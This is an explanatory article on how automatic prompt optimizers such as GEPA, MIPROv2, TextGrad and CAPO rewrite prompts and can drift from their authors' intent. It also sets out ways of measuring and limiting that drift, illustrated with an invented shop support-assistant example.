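# Keeping machine-optimized prompts faithful to the task they were written for

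## How a prompt optimizer rewrites instructions and what can be lost

A prompt is the text that a language model receives along with its input, usually a set of instructions for some task. People tend to write prompts by trial and error, which is slow and sensitive to small details. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even changes in punctuation can affect a model's results. A prompt optimizer is a program that automates the trial and error. It repeatedly rewrites a prompt, measures how well a model does with each version, and keeps the versions that score best.

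Prompt optimization can produce large gains. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the prompt for one part of a question-answering system began as a single line, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query", and the optimizer expanded it into a page of advice. After optimization, the system's score on new test questions rose from 38 to 69. But a score rarely covers everything the author of a prompt cared about, so a rewritten prompt can score higher and serve its author worse. Drift from intent is a change, in the prompt or in the behavior it produces, away from what the author wanted.

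### The loop

Take an invented example. A shop runs a support assistant that answers customers' questions from the text of its returns policy. The employee responsible for it writes this prompt:

> Answer the customer's question from the policy text. Cite the paragraph you relied on. If the policy doesn't address the question, say "not covered". Keep the answer under 60 words.

This is the seed prompt, the human-written text that the optimizer starts from. The task model is the model that follows it to answer customers. To run an optimizer, the author also needs example questions and a target metric, the score the optimizer tries to raise. Suppose she collects 400 old customer questions with their correct answers, and her metric gives one point when the assistant's answer agrees with the correct one and zero otherwise. The seed prompt's requirements for citations, length and the "not covered"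 reply are unscored requirements, because the metric doesn't measure them.

The search then goes roughly like this.

1. The author divides the questions into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. The task model answers some training questions under the current prompt, and the metric scores the answers.
3. A language model called the proposer receives the current prompt and some account of how it performed, and writes a new version.
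4. The task model answers questions under the new version. If the score is good enough, the optimizer keeps the version as a candidate.
5. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The optimizer returns the candidate with the best average on the validation questions.
6. The author runs the winner on the test questions, which have played no part in the search.

Optimizers differ in the order and details of their steps. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the optimizers could read the training items in full but had only restricted access to the validation items, mainly through scores. One search ran the system 6,871 times without requiring anyone to read a candidate prompt.

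The final test guards against a prompt that works on its training questions but fails on new ones. It can't reveal a gap in the metric, because it uses the same metric. For example, the test score won't change if the support assistant stops citing paragraphs, since the metric doesn't check for citations.

Li and colleagues write the whole problem as one formula:

$$P^{*} = \arg\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{val}}}\big[\,g(f(P(x)),\,y)\,\big]$$

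Here P is a prompt, x a question from the validation set, y its correct answer, f the task model and g the metric. The best prompt, P*, is the one with the highest average g. The formula includes neither the seed prompt nor anything its author wanted but left out of g. Li and colleagues treat limits on editing or prompt length as extra constraints that particular applications may add.

### GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad

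Loops of this kind differ mainly in what the proposer gets to read and in how the winner emerges.

GEPA, the optimizer of Agrawal and colleagues, maintains a pool of candidate prompts. In each round, it discards prompts that another candidate dominates and picks one at random from the remaining prompts that hold the top score on at least one validation item. This means it does not always build on the prompt with the best overall score. It runs the chosen prompt on a few training items (three, in the published experiments). The proposer receives the prompt, a record of the run, the score, and written feedback from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed criteria. It then diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt. The new version joins the pool only if it scores higher than its parent on the same items, and GEPA then runs it on the whole validation set. At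 the end, GEPA selects the prompt with the highest average validation score.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPRO, an optimizer that chooses instructions and worked examples together. MIPROv2 is the version in DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language model calls. Its proposer writes all the candidate instructions at the start, using the seed instruction, a summary of the data, the program's code, sample inputs and outputs, and a tip. The tip may be "Don't be afraid to be creative!" or a suggestion to invent a high-stakes scenario. The proposer's template also has a slot for earlier instructions with their scores. The optimizer then tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches, using a statistical model to estimate which will do well. From time to time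 it runs the most promising combination on the full set, and it finally returns the best of the combinations it has fully evaluated. Because the list of candidates is fixed before this search begins, a rule that the proposer left out of an instruction is never added back.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) adapts an idea from neural network training, where an error signal travels backwards from the output to the parts that produced it. In TextGrad, the signal is written criticism. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, divides each round into three stages: one model compares the output with the expected answer and criticizes it, another turns the criticism into suggestions for the prompt, and a third rewrites the prompt to follow them. Users can add constraints in plain language, such as a fixed format for the last line, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn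 that models follow constraints less reliably as more are added. Agrawal and colleagues describe TextGrad as building only on the top-scoring candidate prompt.

This kind of optimizer uses written feedback to revise prompts and the score to choose which ones to keep. For example, if an evaluator notes that an answer lacks a citation, the proposer might strengthen the citation rule. But the optimizer keeps the stronger rule only if the prompt containing it also scores higher than the alternatives.

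### What the author wants, what the prompt contains, what the metric scores

The author of the support prompt wants customers to get correct answers that the shop can stand behind. She presumably also wants the assistant to stay polite, reveal nothing about other customers, and pass angry customers to a colleague. None of this is in her four sentences, either because it did not occur to her or because she assumed the model would do it anyway. The seed prompt therefore states her intent incompletely, and the metric covers only one of its sentences.

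A seed prompt can also be wrong. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had a model sort iris flowers into three species and accidentally misspelled one of the names as "versicolour". They kept the mistake to test optimization from a faulty prompt. Instruction-only optimization raised accuracy on the test flowers from 32 to 56.7 percent, and they report that it helped correct the mistake. When they spelled the name properly, the same optimizer lowered accuracy from 40.9 to 36.4 percent. The test set held only 75 flowers, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the optimizer clearly came closer to what the prompt's writers meant by changing their text, so an account of drift should not treat every departure from the seed as damage.

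An optimizer may never recover what the author knows but does not write down. In the same study, a program for predicting heart disease started from a seed instruction with no diagnostic criteria. Optimizing only the instruction left accuracy about the same, at 25.8 percent compared with 26.8 before. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suspect that their optimizers could not infer the missing criteria. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to propose instructions, and stronger models may well infer more. But even a stronger model has only the material it is given, and 400 questions about returns contain little about how to treat an angry customer.

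A high score is weak evidence that a prompt still describes the task. One task used by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues consisted of logic puzzles with nested negations. The best instruction from one search describes a detective at a crime scene, a suspect in gloves and a weapon without fingerprints, and tells the model to decide whether the suspect can be inferred to have committed the crime. A reader could not tell from this instruction what the program was for, yet it scored 65.4 on the training items, compared with 57.0 for the bare starting prompt. The proposer had apparently copied the flavor of the sample puzzles into the instruction. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call this overfitting and guess that such an instruction helps because it works as one more example.

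Whoever sets up the search decides how much of the seed prompt the metric covers. HotpotQA is a collection of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For one experiment, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues added odd formatting rules to it (names of people in lowercase, "Peace!" after a date), wrote the rules into the seed prompt, and scored the answers on every rule. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, also used HotpotQA, but gave the optimizers a score only for answer correctness. Their seed prompt contained rules much like the shop's: output in a fixed format, cite the supporting paragraphs, reply "UNANSWERABLE" when the context is insufficient, and keep the answer to 20 words. Han and Kim regard leaving such rules unscored as typical.

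### How a requirement gets lost

Suppose the shop's optimizer finishes and returns this:

> Answer the customer's question from the policy text. Refund periods depend on how the customer paid, so check the payment method first. Always give a definite answer. Cite the paragraph where helpful. If the policy is silent on the question, say "not covered". Begin by summarizing the customer's situation in one sentence.

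The rewritten prompt no longer contains the 60-word limit. Deletions are the easiest losses to find, because comparing the two texts reveals them. But a rewrite can delete a sentence and still keep its requirement in other words. In an example from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, accuracy rose from 77.8 to 91.9 percent while the words "Think step by step" disappeared from the prompt. The new prompt still asks for step-by-step work, since it directs the model to list the items, add up their quantities and double-check the count.

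The citation rule has become weaker, because "Cite the paragraph" required a citation and "where helpful" lets the model decide. The TextGrad example also weakens a rule. The seed prompt required the answer on the last line of the response, in a set form. The optimized prompt kept the form but required only that the final answer be "clearly indicated". A person reading the response would hardly notice the difference, but a program that reads only the last line might miss the answer.

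The prompt still contains the "not covered" rule word for word, but the sentence "Always give a definite answer" contradicts it. The author collected questions that her staff had answered from the policy, so every question in her training, validation and test sets has an answer there, and "not covered" is always marked wrong. (Han and Kim's training and validation sets for their question-answering tasks also held only answerable questions.) The task model sometimes replies "not covered" when the policy answers the question indirectly, and the proposer receives that failure with the correct answer. Given that evidence, adding "Always give a definite answer" is a sensible fix, and it raises the scores on all three sets. But when a customer asks whether the shop will pay out a gift card in cash, which the policy doesn't address, a model that follows the more emphatic of the two instructions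 will invent a refund rule.

The opening summary is a requirement that nobody asked for. It uses up words that the author wanted to save and may puzzle customers who expected an answer. Agrawal and colleagues document a similar case in a task where a model rewrites a private query so that an outside model can help without learning who the user is. Their seed prompt was two sentences long. A later version, which raised the score from 82.26 to 94.44, required a paragraph of reasoning about privacy and stated, "This explanation is mandatory". The metric measured response quality and the leakage of personal information. The text of the seed did not ask for this reasoning, though the added requirement may have been harmless, since the software around the prompt may already have collected it.

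The sentence about payment methods is also new, and it is the kind of addition an optimizer is meant to make. If the policy does work that way, the author would have written the sentence herself had she thought of it. An addition counts as drift if she would delete it on reading it, and we can't tell from the seed prompt or the metric whether she would.

Some of these changes raise the score and others are accidents. "Not covered" replies lower the score on the author's questions, so the search favors prompts that suppress them. The word limit may lower it too, if longer answers are more often correct. The citation rule probably has no effect on the score, so it lasts only as long as the proposer happens to copy it. Requirements do seem to be copied usually. Han and Kim searched their optimized question-answering prompts for the key phrase of each requirement and found it in 61 of 63 cases.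 They also measured how often the outputs broke the requirements, and the results depended largely on a cap on output length. Because they searched the prompts for fixed strings, their check would have caught the missing word limit but not "where helpful" or "Always give a definite answer".

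## How drift from the original intent can be measured

Han and Kim's search for key phrases gives a yes or no for each requirement, while most other measures estimate how far a prompt has drifted. Some of these compare the wording of two prompts, which is quick and needs no test data. Others run both prompts on the same inputs and compare the task model's behavior, which takes more computation but comes closer to measuring what the prompt's author cares about.

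Suppose the shop's author adds a fifth sentence to her seed prompt before optimization: "If the customer is angry or mentions legal action, pass the conversation to a colleague." The seed prompt now has 45 words.

### Counting changed words

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. If the optimizer only inserts the sentence "Always give a definite answer", the edit distance in words is 5. Longer texts leave room for more edits, so people often divide by the length of the longer text. If the optimized prompt has 50 words, that gives 5/50, or 0.10, on a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with no words in common. The same calculation works with characters instead of words.

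Lexical overlap ignores word order. A common version is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The 45-word seed has 34 distinct words. The inserted sentence adds three more ("always", "give" and "definite"), so the similarity is 34/37, or 0.92.

Both numbers correctly describe a small edit. They carry no information about its effect, which in this case is that the task model starts inventing refund rules. Word counts can even put edits in the wrong order. Here are three possible rewrites of "Cite the paragraph you relied on":

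| New wording | Effect on the rule | Edit distance in words | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't cite the paragraph you relied on" | Reverses it | 1 | 0.86 |
| "Cite the paragraph where helpful" | Weakens it | 3 | 0.38 |
| "Name the passage that supports your reply" | Keeps it | 6 | 0.08 |

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same pattern in a small set of test sentences. Natural reversals had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful full rewordings about 0.06. This is because reversing an instruction usually takes a change of one or two words, while fully rewording it replaces nearly all of them.

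Edit distance is more useful for tracking how a search progresses. TextResNet is a method related to TextGrad for systems in which several model calls feed into one another. In *TextResNet*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved the prompts at intervals during a 100-step run on HotpotQA and calculated the normalized edit distance between consecutive snapshots. The distance fell from 0.416 for steps 0 to 25 to 0.150 for steps 25 to 75, and then to 0.049 for steps 75 to 100. They report that early edits mostly added checks on input quality, middle ones refined the output, and the last ones adjusted formatting and boundary conditions.

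These distances show that the rewriting slowed down. They don't give the distance between the final prompt and the seed, because a later edit can undo an earlier one or add to it. They also don't show whether the late edits were harmless. In the shop's prompt, the 60-word limit is a formatting rule and "not covered" is a boundary condition, so even the smallest kind of edit could remove either.

### Distance between embeddings

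An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, from a few hundred to several thousand of them. Training moves the lists for similar texts closer together and the lists for dissimilar texts further apart. To compare two texts, people usually treat their embeddings u and v as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

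The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity.

Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, use cosine distance to define drift for prompts that generate images. Their "semantic drift" is the distance between the embeddings of the initial prompt and the optimized one, and it counts as significant once it reaches a threshold that the user chooses. (They also use the distance as a penalty during training.)

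Embeddings can detect a change of subject. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) found that embedding scores for sentence pairs rose with human ratings of their similarity. So if an optimizer replaced instructions about refunds with a story about a detective, the cosine distance would probably show it.

Cao concludes that embedding models treat a sentence and its negation as roughly similar, giving more weight to topic and syntax than to negation. In one example, the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" was compared with a close paraphrase, which people rated at 0.96 out of 1, and with a simple negation. Across nine embedding models, cosine similarity to the headline ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation. The negation was closer to the headline in eight of the models and tied in the ninth. This example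 is somewhat extreme. Across all the pairs that people had rated between 0.8 and 1, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77 percent of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, it was about even.

Frias audited a "drift guard" from a working agent system. The guard compared a rewritten instruction with the original and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and it caught none of them because the lowest similarity was 0.832. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to begin with "Administer", and the pair scored 0.9608.

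A stricter threshold would not have fixed the guard, because faithful rewordings scored in the same range as harmful edits, between 0.869 and 0.993. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test items, the guard's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on harmful and faithful edits) was at most 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Frias also calculated, for each type of edit, how often a harmful edit got a larger drift score than a faithful one. Guessing would again give 50 percent. On separately written test sentences, the figure was 44 percent for negation, 12.5 percent for weakening "must" to "should", and 7 percent for changing a quantity. The guard nearly always scored a faithful rewording as a bigger change than a wrong number. An optimizer that turns "Cite the paragraph" into "Cite the paragraph where helpful" also weakens an instruction, a kind of edit on which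 the guard did much worse than guessing.

This evidence comes from one author, one system and a few dozen sentences, and it doesn't show that embeddings lack the relevant information. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two strongest of nine configurations ranked the reversal as further away in 79 to 90 percent of comparisons. But an optimizer's edits aren't matched for shared words, and with one of those stronger models installed, the guard did no better than chance on the separately written sentences. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes another remedy, retraining embedding models on examples of negation and hedging.

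*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also found that embeddings often miss differences in numbers. It paired each of 1,000 financial questions, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", with two answers that differed only in a number, for example a 20 percent stake and a 5 percent stake. Across 13 models and several number formats, the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54 percent of the time. The best models reached 74 percent on decimals such as 0.8 but were close to guessing on four-digit numbers.

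*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tests whether a larger numerical change produces a larger change in the embedding. In the two models it examines most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two look more alike as strings. Across 24 models, the embeddings put pairs of measurements in the right order 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and newer or larger models were not clearly better. So if an optimizer changes a prompt's word limit, the cosine distance between the old and new prompts is a poor guide to whether the new limit is 65 words or 600.

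### Asking a language model whether the intent survives

A language-model judge compares the original and optimized prompts to answer a question such as "Does the new prompt still require a citation in every answer?" It can detect that "Name the passage that supports your reply" keeps the rule and that adding "where helpful" weakens it. However, it is hard to know how often the judge answers such questions correctly.

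Judges have agreed well with people on short texts. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) studies whether models can predict what users will ask for when they edit a text. Its judge decided whether a predicted request would lead to the same edit as the real one, which is close to deciding whether two instructions mean the same thing in practice. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 100 pairs. It voted three times on each pair, and agreement was 95 percent when the votes were unanimous but only two out of four when they were split. Four pairs are too few to establish much, but sending split votes to a person seems sensible.

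*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) used a judge to find criteria that a report met before a revision but not after it. Two of the study's authors reviewed 30 such cases and agreed with at least 95 percent of the judge's verdicts, both on the reports before revision and on the revised ones. However, they could see those verdicts while deciding, which tends to raise agreement. They also reviewed only cases where the judge had found a break, so the figure doesn't measure how many breaks the judge missed, which is the more dangerous error for someone guarding against drift.

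A judge may also approve a pair simply because the two texts look alike. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording text without changing its meaning, reports edit distance next to the judge's verdict, because a verdict of "same meaning" is informative only if the wording has changed. As a control, the same judge rated edits that were meant to change the content. It accepted 15 percent of those and 67 percent of the edits meant to preserve meaning. The judge clearly separated the two groups, but neither figure is an error rate, because some edits in each group may not have had the intended effect.

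Language models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37 to 71 percent of the answers were the same as without the "not", for example "Madrid". Answering a question is a different task from comparing two prompts, so this doesn't tell us how often a judge would miss a reversed instruction, but it is a good reason to include some when testing one.

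Even people don't fully agree on whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), five annotators rated how well rewritten lines kept their meaning. Their agreement was 0.608 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025), annotators compared 100 prompts with versions rewritten by a model. They judged that 74 percent of the rewrites strongly maintained the user's intent, 21 percent "somewhat" maintained it, and 5 percent did less than that. A yes-or-no judge would have the most trouble with the middle group, because a careful person could reasonably give either answer.

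An author who wants to rely on a judge therefore needs some pairs that people have labeled. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests judges on sentences with deliberately altered claims, and uses human annotators to decide whether each edit broadened or narrowed the claim. If a model supplied those labels, the test would measure only whether two models agree. The shop's author could label a few dozen pairs of prompts herself, including pairs with weakened rules, changed numbers and contradictions as well as deletions. The tests above used short texts or single criteria, and a judge that handles those well may do worse on a page-long prompt in which two distant sentences conflict.

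### Comparing what the model does under two prompts

Under a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. For an original prompt p* and a new prompt p, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, write it as

$$d_{KL}(p^{*} \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^{*})}\big[\log P(d \mid p^{*}) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

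where d is an output. To estimate it, they sample outputs under the original prompt, calculate how probable each one is under both prompts, and average the differences between the logarithms. The divergence is zero only if the two prompts lead to exactly the same probabilities. Nothing in the formula depends on how the prompts are worded.

Melamed and colleagues used this measure to show how differently two prompts can be worded and still produce similar outputs. They took 100 ordinary instructions and had Vicuna-7B, a small language model, generate 100 outputs for each. Then they searched for another prompt that made those same outputs as probable as possible. This minimizes the estimated divergence, since the terms for the original prompt stay fixed. Their search method swaps individual tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and uses the model's gradients to find swaps that make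 the outputs more probable. The most effective version started from a prompt that GPT-4 had guessed from the outputs.

The search often produced prompts that looked like nonsense. For "Describe the star formation process", it found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", which had a divergence of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4 produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a typical output of the original prompt was about 80 times less probable under the garbled prompt and about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's question. The search's prompt was closer to the original than GPT-4's in 92 percent of comparisons. Melamed and colleagues call the prompts found by the search evil twins.

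Many of the optimized twins also worked on models that were not used in the search. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 3 according to how well it answered the original instruction. Gemini Pro's responses earned the top rating on 75 of the 100 twins, and Claude 3 Haiku's on 36. GPT-4 gave its own responses the bottom rating on 31. The twins therefore preserved the original intent only in part, and these results are limited to models from 2023 and early 2024.

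The twins show that a text can lose its readable meaning and keep much of its effect. Someone who asked for a description of star formation would probably be happy with an answer to GPT-4's paraphrase, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", yet the paraphrase's KL divergence was nearly four times the twin's. The comparison favors the twins because the search that produced them minimized KL divergence and GPT-4 didn't. But KL divergence also counts every change in phrasing, length and layout, including changes nobody minds.

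The support assistant gives an example in which the two come apart badly. When a customer asks about cashing out a gift card, suppose the assistant says "not covered" 90 percent of the time under the seed prompt and invents a rule the other 10 percent. Under the optimized prompt, the figures are 30 and 70 percent. Looking only at that choice, the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.79$$

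If one question in twenty is of this kind and nothing else changes, the average divergence over all questions is 0.04. Suppose the only effect of a different rewrite is that 95 percent of answers open with a summary of the customer's situation, instead of 5 percent. The divergence is then 2.65 on every question. The summaries score more than sixty times higher than the invented refunds, even though the summaries are a nuisance and the refunds could cost the shop money.

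The order of the two prompts matters too. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, averages the divergence over task inputs and samples from the new behavior instead of the old:

$$d(\pi,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here π₀ is the model's behavior under the baseline prompt and π is its behavior under the new one. For the gift-card question, this gives 1.03 instead of 0.79. Wahi's version rises more steeply when a new prompt regularly produces something that used to be rare, so it is better suited to looking for new faults. Wahi also points out that one added line can change behavior a great deal while a long addition changes it little, so measuring the text can't replace measuring the behavior.

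### Counting broken requirements

Net regression looks at one requirement at a time. The author runs the seed prompt and the optimized prompt on the same test items and checks every output. In Han and Kim's definitions, a new violation is an item that met the requirement under the seed prompt and breaks it under the optimized one, and a repair is the reverse. Then

$$\text{net regression} = \frac{\text{new violations} - \text{repairs}}{\text{number of test items}}$$

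Suppose the shop's author checks 200 test questions for citations and gets these results:

| | Cites under the optimized prompt | Doesn't cite under the optimized prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites under the seed prompt | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Doesn't cite under the seed prompt | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

There are 30 new violations and 12 repairs, so the net regression is (30 − 12)/200, or 9 percent. This equals the fall in the share of answers with a citation, from 85 to 76 percent. The two counts are worth reporting separately, because 18 new violations and no repairs would also give 9 percent. In that case, though, the optimized prompt would have changed 18 answers for the worse instead of changing 42 in both directions. (Applied to correct answers, the same table shows how many solved items a new prompt retains.)

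Some of the difference may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Han and Kim ran their seed prompt twice, compared the two runs in the same way, and found new violations on at most 0.7 percent of items. The result also depends on which questions happen to be in the test set. With 200 items, a rough 95 percent interval around the shop's 9 percent runs from 3 to 15 percent, so the author can be fairly sure that citations got worse but much less sure by how much.

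A measure of drift is only as reliable as the check used to compute it. Han and Kim's program checked that every cited title appeared in the input and that answers to answerable questions had at least one citation, but not that the cited paragraph supported the answer. They also counted any output the program couldn't read as violating every content requirement, so a single fault could count as several. To separate unreadable outputs from content violations, they recalculated the net regression using only items where both outputs were readable.

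The test items matter as much as the check. To test the "not covered" rule, the shop's author has to add questions that the policy doesn't cover, because it covers all her old ones. Han and Kim included such questions in their test sets, partly by removing the supporting paragraphs from HotpotQA items.

### The reference is not the intent

Edit distance, embedding distance and KL divergence all measure drift from the seed prompt. Net regression measures it against a list of checks, and a judge measures it against whatever text the author provides. Any of these references can be wrong. For example, a prompt that exactly reproduced the effect of the misspelled iris prompt, including its mistake, would have a KL divergence of zero.

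A list of checks can also miss part of the original intent. The person who wrote the shop's prompt wants other customers' details kept private, but she never wrote this down and has no check for it. If the seed prompt already lets the assistant reveal someone else's order, an optimized prompt that behaves identically will show no drift on any of these measures.

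## The case for free rewriting under a complete metric

The simplest response to drift is to score everything that matters and let the optimizer rewrite the prompt freely. If the shop's author wants citations, she adds a citation check to the target metric. Prompts that produce fewer citations then score lower, and the search tends to discard them.

On this view, the seed prompt is a rough draft. The author wrote it before seeing many of the task model's answers, and she might have worded it differently a week later. Customers never read the prompt, so its wording matters only for its effect on the answers. Keeping a sentence just because it was in the draft can do harm, as it would have with the misspelled iris species.

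A restriction on the search also can't raise the best score available. If S is the set of prompts that a restriction allows and P is the set of all prompts, then for any metric g

$$\max_{p \in S} g(p) \le \max_{p \in P} g(p)$$

So if the metric covers everything the author wants, freezing text or limiting edits can only rule out prompts she would have preferred. But the inequality applies to a perfect search. Real searches may try very few prompts (between 1 and 10 per run in Han and Kim's experiments), and a restriction might help such a short search avoid bad candidates.

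Optimizers that rewrite prompts freely have produced good results. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA raised scores by 13 percent in aggregate, compared with 5.6 percent for MIPROv2. On one open model, GEPA also beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, by an average of 6 percent across six tasks, and it used up to 35 times fewer runs of the system.

The published prompts help explain the gains. According to the page of advice GEPA generated for the question-answering system, the first search usually finds documents about one entity, and the missing facts are often in documents about a related or broader one. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region. The one-line seed prompt contained none of this advice, so a rule keeping the new prompt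 close to the old wording would probably have excluded it.

There is also evidence that models can meet a requirement that the prompt doesn't state. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and built an automatic check for each. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7 percent of the time on average. When a prompt stated 19 at once, compliance fell to 85 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow long lists better.

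Yang and colleagues then built an optimizer that decides which requirements to mention. It scores each prompt on all the requirements, including those the prompt omits. Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, the optimizer deleted about half of the requirements, and average compliance rose by 3.8 points. The model often met the deleted requirements by default. Compliance with some requirements may have fallen even though the average rose, but an author who insisted on keeping every sentence would have had a longer prompt and lower overall compliance.

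### Combining several requirements

Suppose the shop's author scores both correctness and citations, and the search finds four prompts. The last two columns show weighted sums, calculated by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Answers with a citation | Equal weights | 80% correctness, 20% citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 75 | 84 |
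| B | 82% | 80% | 81 | 81.6 |
| C | 78% | 98% | 88 | 82 |
| D | 80% | 75% | 77.5 | 79 |

Equal weights select C, and the 80/20 weights select A. The author must choose the weights before the search, when she may not know how many correct answers a citation is worth. In *MO-CAPO*, Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about optimizers that subtract a penalty for prompt length.

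No choice of weights selects B. Prompt A wins when correctness has more than 76 percent of the weight, and C wins when it has less. Yet B is best if the author can accept a missing citation in one answer out of five and otherwise wants as many correct answers as possible. Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *MORL-Prompt* that maximizing the average of several scores doesn't necessarily produce a balanced prompt.

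A Pareto front requires no weights. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one. Here B dominates D. No prompt dominates A, B or C, so those three form the Pareto front, and the author can choose among them after comparing their trade-offs.

(GEPA's name is short for Genetic-Pareto, but its front compares prompts across individual validation questions, not across requirements.)

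MO-CAPO searches for prompts with the best trade-offs between accuracy and running cost, calculating cost from the prices of input and output tokens. It tries each new prompt on small blocks of data and stops early if a similar prompt already dominates it. In 8 of 12 combinations of model and task, it found a better set of prompts than a standard evolutionary method. *Pareto Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts, using which of two prompts dominates the other as the training signal.

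Fronts also have weaknesses. Büssing and colleagues point out that a prompt on the front in the development data may be dominated on new data. The search also needs enough candidates to compare. *MAGE* (2026) reports that three candidates per round differed too little in accuracy for dominance to be useful, while five were enough. As the number of requirements grows, it becomes rare for one prompt to match or beat another on all of them, so the front may include almost every prompt.

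Every prompt on a Pareto front can also fail a minimum standard. If the shop needs citations in 99 percent of answers, A, B and C are all unacceptable, but they are still the front. With hard constraints, the optimizer looks for the most accurate prompt among those that meet every limit. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) treats finding that prompt and finding the Pareto front as two separate problems, with an algorithm for each.

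### How CAPO searches within limits

Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, describe an optimizer built for hard constraints. (MO-CAPO extends a different optimizer with the same name.) They write the problem as

$$\max_{p} R(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(p) \le \tau_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

R is the average task score. Each C is an average cost, such as the share of answers without a citation, and τ is the limit for that cost. CAPO turns this into a single score:

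$$J(p,\lambda) = R(p) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,(C_i(p) - \tau_i)$$

A prompt loses points for exceeding a limit and gains points for staying below it. The weights λ determine how many, and CAPO adjusts them as it goes. A round works like this:

1. The task model runs under each prompt in a pool, and evaluators measure the task score and every cost.
2. CAPO ranks the prompts by J and picks some to rewrite, favoring the higher-ranked ones.
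3. One language model summarizes the failures for each constraint. Another rewrites the chosen prompts, using that summary and the current weights.
4. The task model runs under the new prompts, and CAPO ranks old and new together.
5. For each constraint, CAPO takes the average cost of the top prompts, subtracts the limit, multiplies the result by a step size and adds it to the weight. The weight can't fall below zero or rise above a cap.
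6. The top prompts stay in the pool for the next round.

Suppose the shop allows 20 percent of answers to lack a citation. The weight starts at 1, so C ranks first with a score of 0.78 + 0.18 = 0.96. Only 2 percent of C's answers lack a citation, which is 18 points under the limit, so the weight falls by 0.18 per round if the step size is 1 and only the top prompt counts. After four rounds the weight is 0.28, and A moves ahead of C. But 40 percent of A's answers lack a citation, so the weight goes back up. It ends up oscillating around 0.32, where A and C tie.

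The author never has to choose a weight, but B still never ranks first, because J is a weighted sum at any given moment. Dong and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes conditions that rule this out, but real prompts may not satisfy them. If the author has kept the results for every prompt, she can easily fix this by discarding the prompts that exceed the limit and taking the most accurate of the rest, which is B.

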